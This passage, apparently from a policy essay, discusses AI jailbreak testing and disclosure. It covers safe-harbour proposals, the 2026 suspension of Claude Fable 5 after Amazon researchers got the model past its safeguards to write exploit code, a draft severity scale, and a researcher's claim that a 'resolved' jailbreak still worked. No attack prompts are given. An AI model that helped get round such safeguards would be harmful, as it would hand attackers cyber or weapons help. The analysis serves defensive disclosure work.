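Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the Arena's first competition, in 2024, contestants broke some models with public weights within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become harder to break, and setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000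 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new Arena has exercises for beginners and a route from there to paid testing work.

Developers also invite outside organisations to test a model before its release, when fixing a flaw doesn't interrupt anyone's use of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. These testers get better access than the public, but the developer usually chooses them.

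### Protection for people who report

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks without an AI company's invitation may be breaking its terms of service, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of these penalties discourages useful research, and asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect those people from losing their accounts.

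The second promise is harder to keep. A researcher testing for weapons advice sends the same messages as someone who wants the advice, so a company that waits to find out which it is dealing with may be helping an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could at least offer a fair way to appeal against a suspension. Advance approval makes it easier to tell the two groups apart, but it favours people with connections to those bodies, and the lawyer from Melbourne might not have qualified.

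A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for describing a flaw, so that any developer could reproduce the flaw. It recommended that companies run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them. It also proposed a central body that would pass each report to every company whose models might be affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

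Companies have adopted parts of this, mostly separately and on their own terms. Anthropic's HackerOne programme is a dedicated reporting channel, but it covers only one kind of jailbreak in one model. The CERT Coordination Center's note did what the proposed central body would do, but most of the companies listed in the note gave the center no statement. Professional guidance has moved in the same direction. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, makes reporting and repair the last two of its eight phases of red teaming.

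### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Shortly after the launch, somebody claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

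A separate finding by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. They got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their method isn't known to have come from an automated search.

On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

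Anthropic complied but objected the same day. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all companies would, in its view, stop nearly every new release. Anthropic did agree that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they use a transparent process set out in law.

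The dispute was mostly about what the jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard but did not gain any capability it was meant to block.

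Anthropic also showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, for her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an account Willison quoted on his blog. He also quoted the argument that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison worried that officials without technical knowledge were ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

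The government had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. When Fable 5's safeguards failed three days after release, officials couldn't have known immediately whether the same method would unlock more dangerous help. Testing later showed that the finding was narrow, though most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Moussouris also got the report from Anthropic. Still, the uncertainty better justifies a few days of urgent testing than a suspension of nearly three weeks.

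The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong".

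The 99% figure applies to one specific technique, and Anthropic hasn't said how many variations it tested. Variations matter because altered attacks got past Peng and colleagues' classifier more often. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as Anthropic acknowledges. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. So for this finding, the fix may have inconvenienced programmers without hindering attackers much. Anthropic still had a strong reason to make it, since its product was off the market.

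### How serious is a jailbreak?

Security teams commonly rate software flaws on a shared scale from 0 to 10, which helps them decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks have no agreed scale. Anthropic says this left developers without a standard for deciding which findings were urgent, and governments without one for deciding when to act.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three broad groups. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within the "safety margin", or sometimes to an ambiguous one. The safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets a whole class of it. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor.

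It is also drafting a more detailed scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Speeds up the work of experts significantly |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many different targets or techniques |
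| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to obtain | Widely known and available online |

The first criterion would have been the most useful in June, because it measures what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. A success rate doesn't measure this, since an attack that always works may produce only what a search engine would. The first score will also change over time even if the jailbreak doesn't, because other models keep improving and the help it provides becomes easier to get elsewhere. The fourth score can rise just because people are discussing the jailbreak, which a government ban encourages.

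Anthropic hasn't yet said how the four scores would combine into one, and two people could weigh them differently. Also, a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model benefits from a low rating. Anthropic's tests of other models on the Amazon findings were a good way to measure capability gain, but somebody without a product at stake should be able to repeat them. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. This would help only if Anthropic and the government agree on what is significant.

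For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It announced no deadlines for milder jailbreaks, which will probably be most of what researchers report.

### A jailbreak marked as resolved

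Kuszmar's jailbreak from the 2025 note came up again at the end of 2026. In July, his *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) had described several techniques that worked on nearly all the major language models, and had called for slower deployment and large-scale safety research. On 5 December, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported his complaint about how Anthropic had handled them (*Anthropic*, 2026). According to the article, two of his seven techniques had worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before the company's stock market launch in November, he tried one of the two again with the same prompts. He says it still worked and that Anthropic didn't answer his further reports.

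This is Kuszmar's own account, and Anthropic may disagree. If he is right, the jailbreak worked about 20 months after the CERT Coordination Center first told Anthropic about it. Anthropic may still have repaired it at some point, because it has replaced its models several times since March 2025, and a repair to one model can be lost in the next. "Resolved" may also have meant only that someone had closed the report.

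Kuszmar argues that even the simplest blocklist would have stopped his prompts. This is true, but an attacker could reword them, so Anthropic could reasonably have rejected a blocklist as a fix. Not noticing that the prompts still worked is harder to excuse. A developer can keep every reported jailbreak and test each new model against all of them before release, as software companies do with old bugs. This would take little computing power and would at least show when an earlier fix no longer worked.

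Anthropic might also have decided that the jailbreak wasn't worth much effort. The CERT Coordination Center had described both jailbreaks in its note as "of low severity on their own". On Anthropic's proposed scale, Kuszmar's jailbreak would probably score low for capability gain if the answers contained only what people can find elsewhere. It would probably score high for discoverability, because a public note has described it since 2025. But iGuRu.gr reports that his techniques together produced drug recipes and advice on enriching uranium for weapons. A researcher who gets answers like these will expect a reply, even if the company has good reasons to think the answers are useless.

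Anthropic seems to have considered the Amazon finding minor too, yet trained a new classifier against it in less than three weeks. The two cases differ in many ways, including the model and the type of harm, so they are weak evidence about how the company sets its priorities. The most obvious difference is that one report reached the US government and led to a ban. If researchers conclude that a company acts quickly only when forced, they have more reason to go to officials or journalists instead of reporting privately.

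The Fable 5 case could also make companies less welcoming of jailbreak reports. Before June 2026, a report of a narrow jailbreak might have meant some extra work and mild embarrassment for a developer. Now developers have seen such a report lead to a product's removal from the market, and they may prefer testers who have signed nondisclosure agreements. If governments used an agreed severity scale, developers would be less afraid of reports because they could expect a minor finding to have minor consequences.

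Some people who find jailbreaks don't intend to report them. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes people who hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before companies fix the weakness. A bounty might persuade some of them to sell to the developer instead, but only if it pays more than the jailbreak is worth to them. Researchers who do want the weakness fixed might care more about a quick reply and an honest account of what the company changed than about $25,000, and both would cost the company much less.
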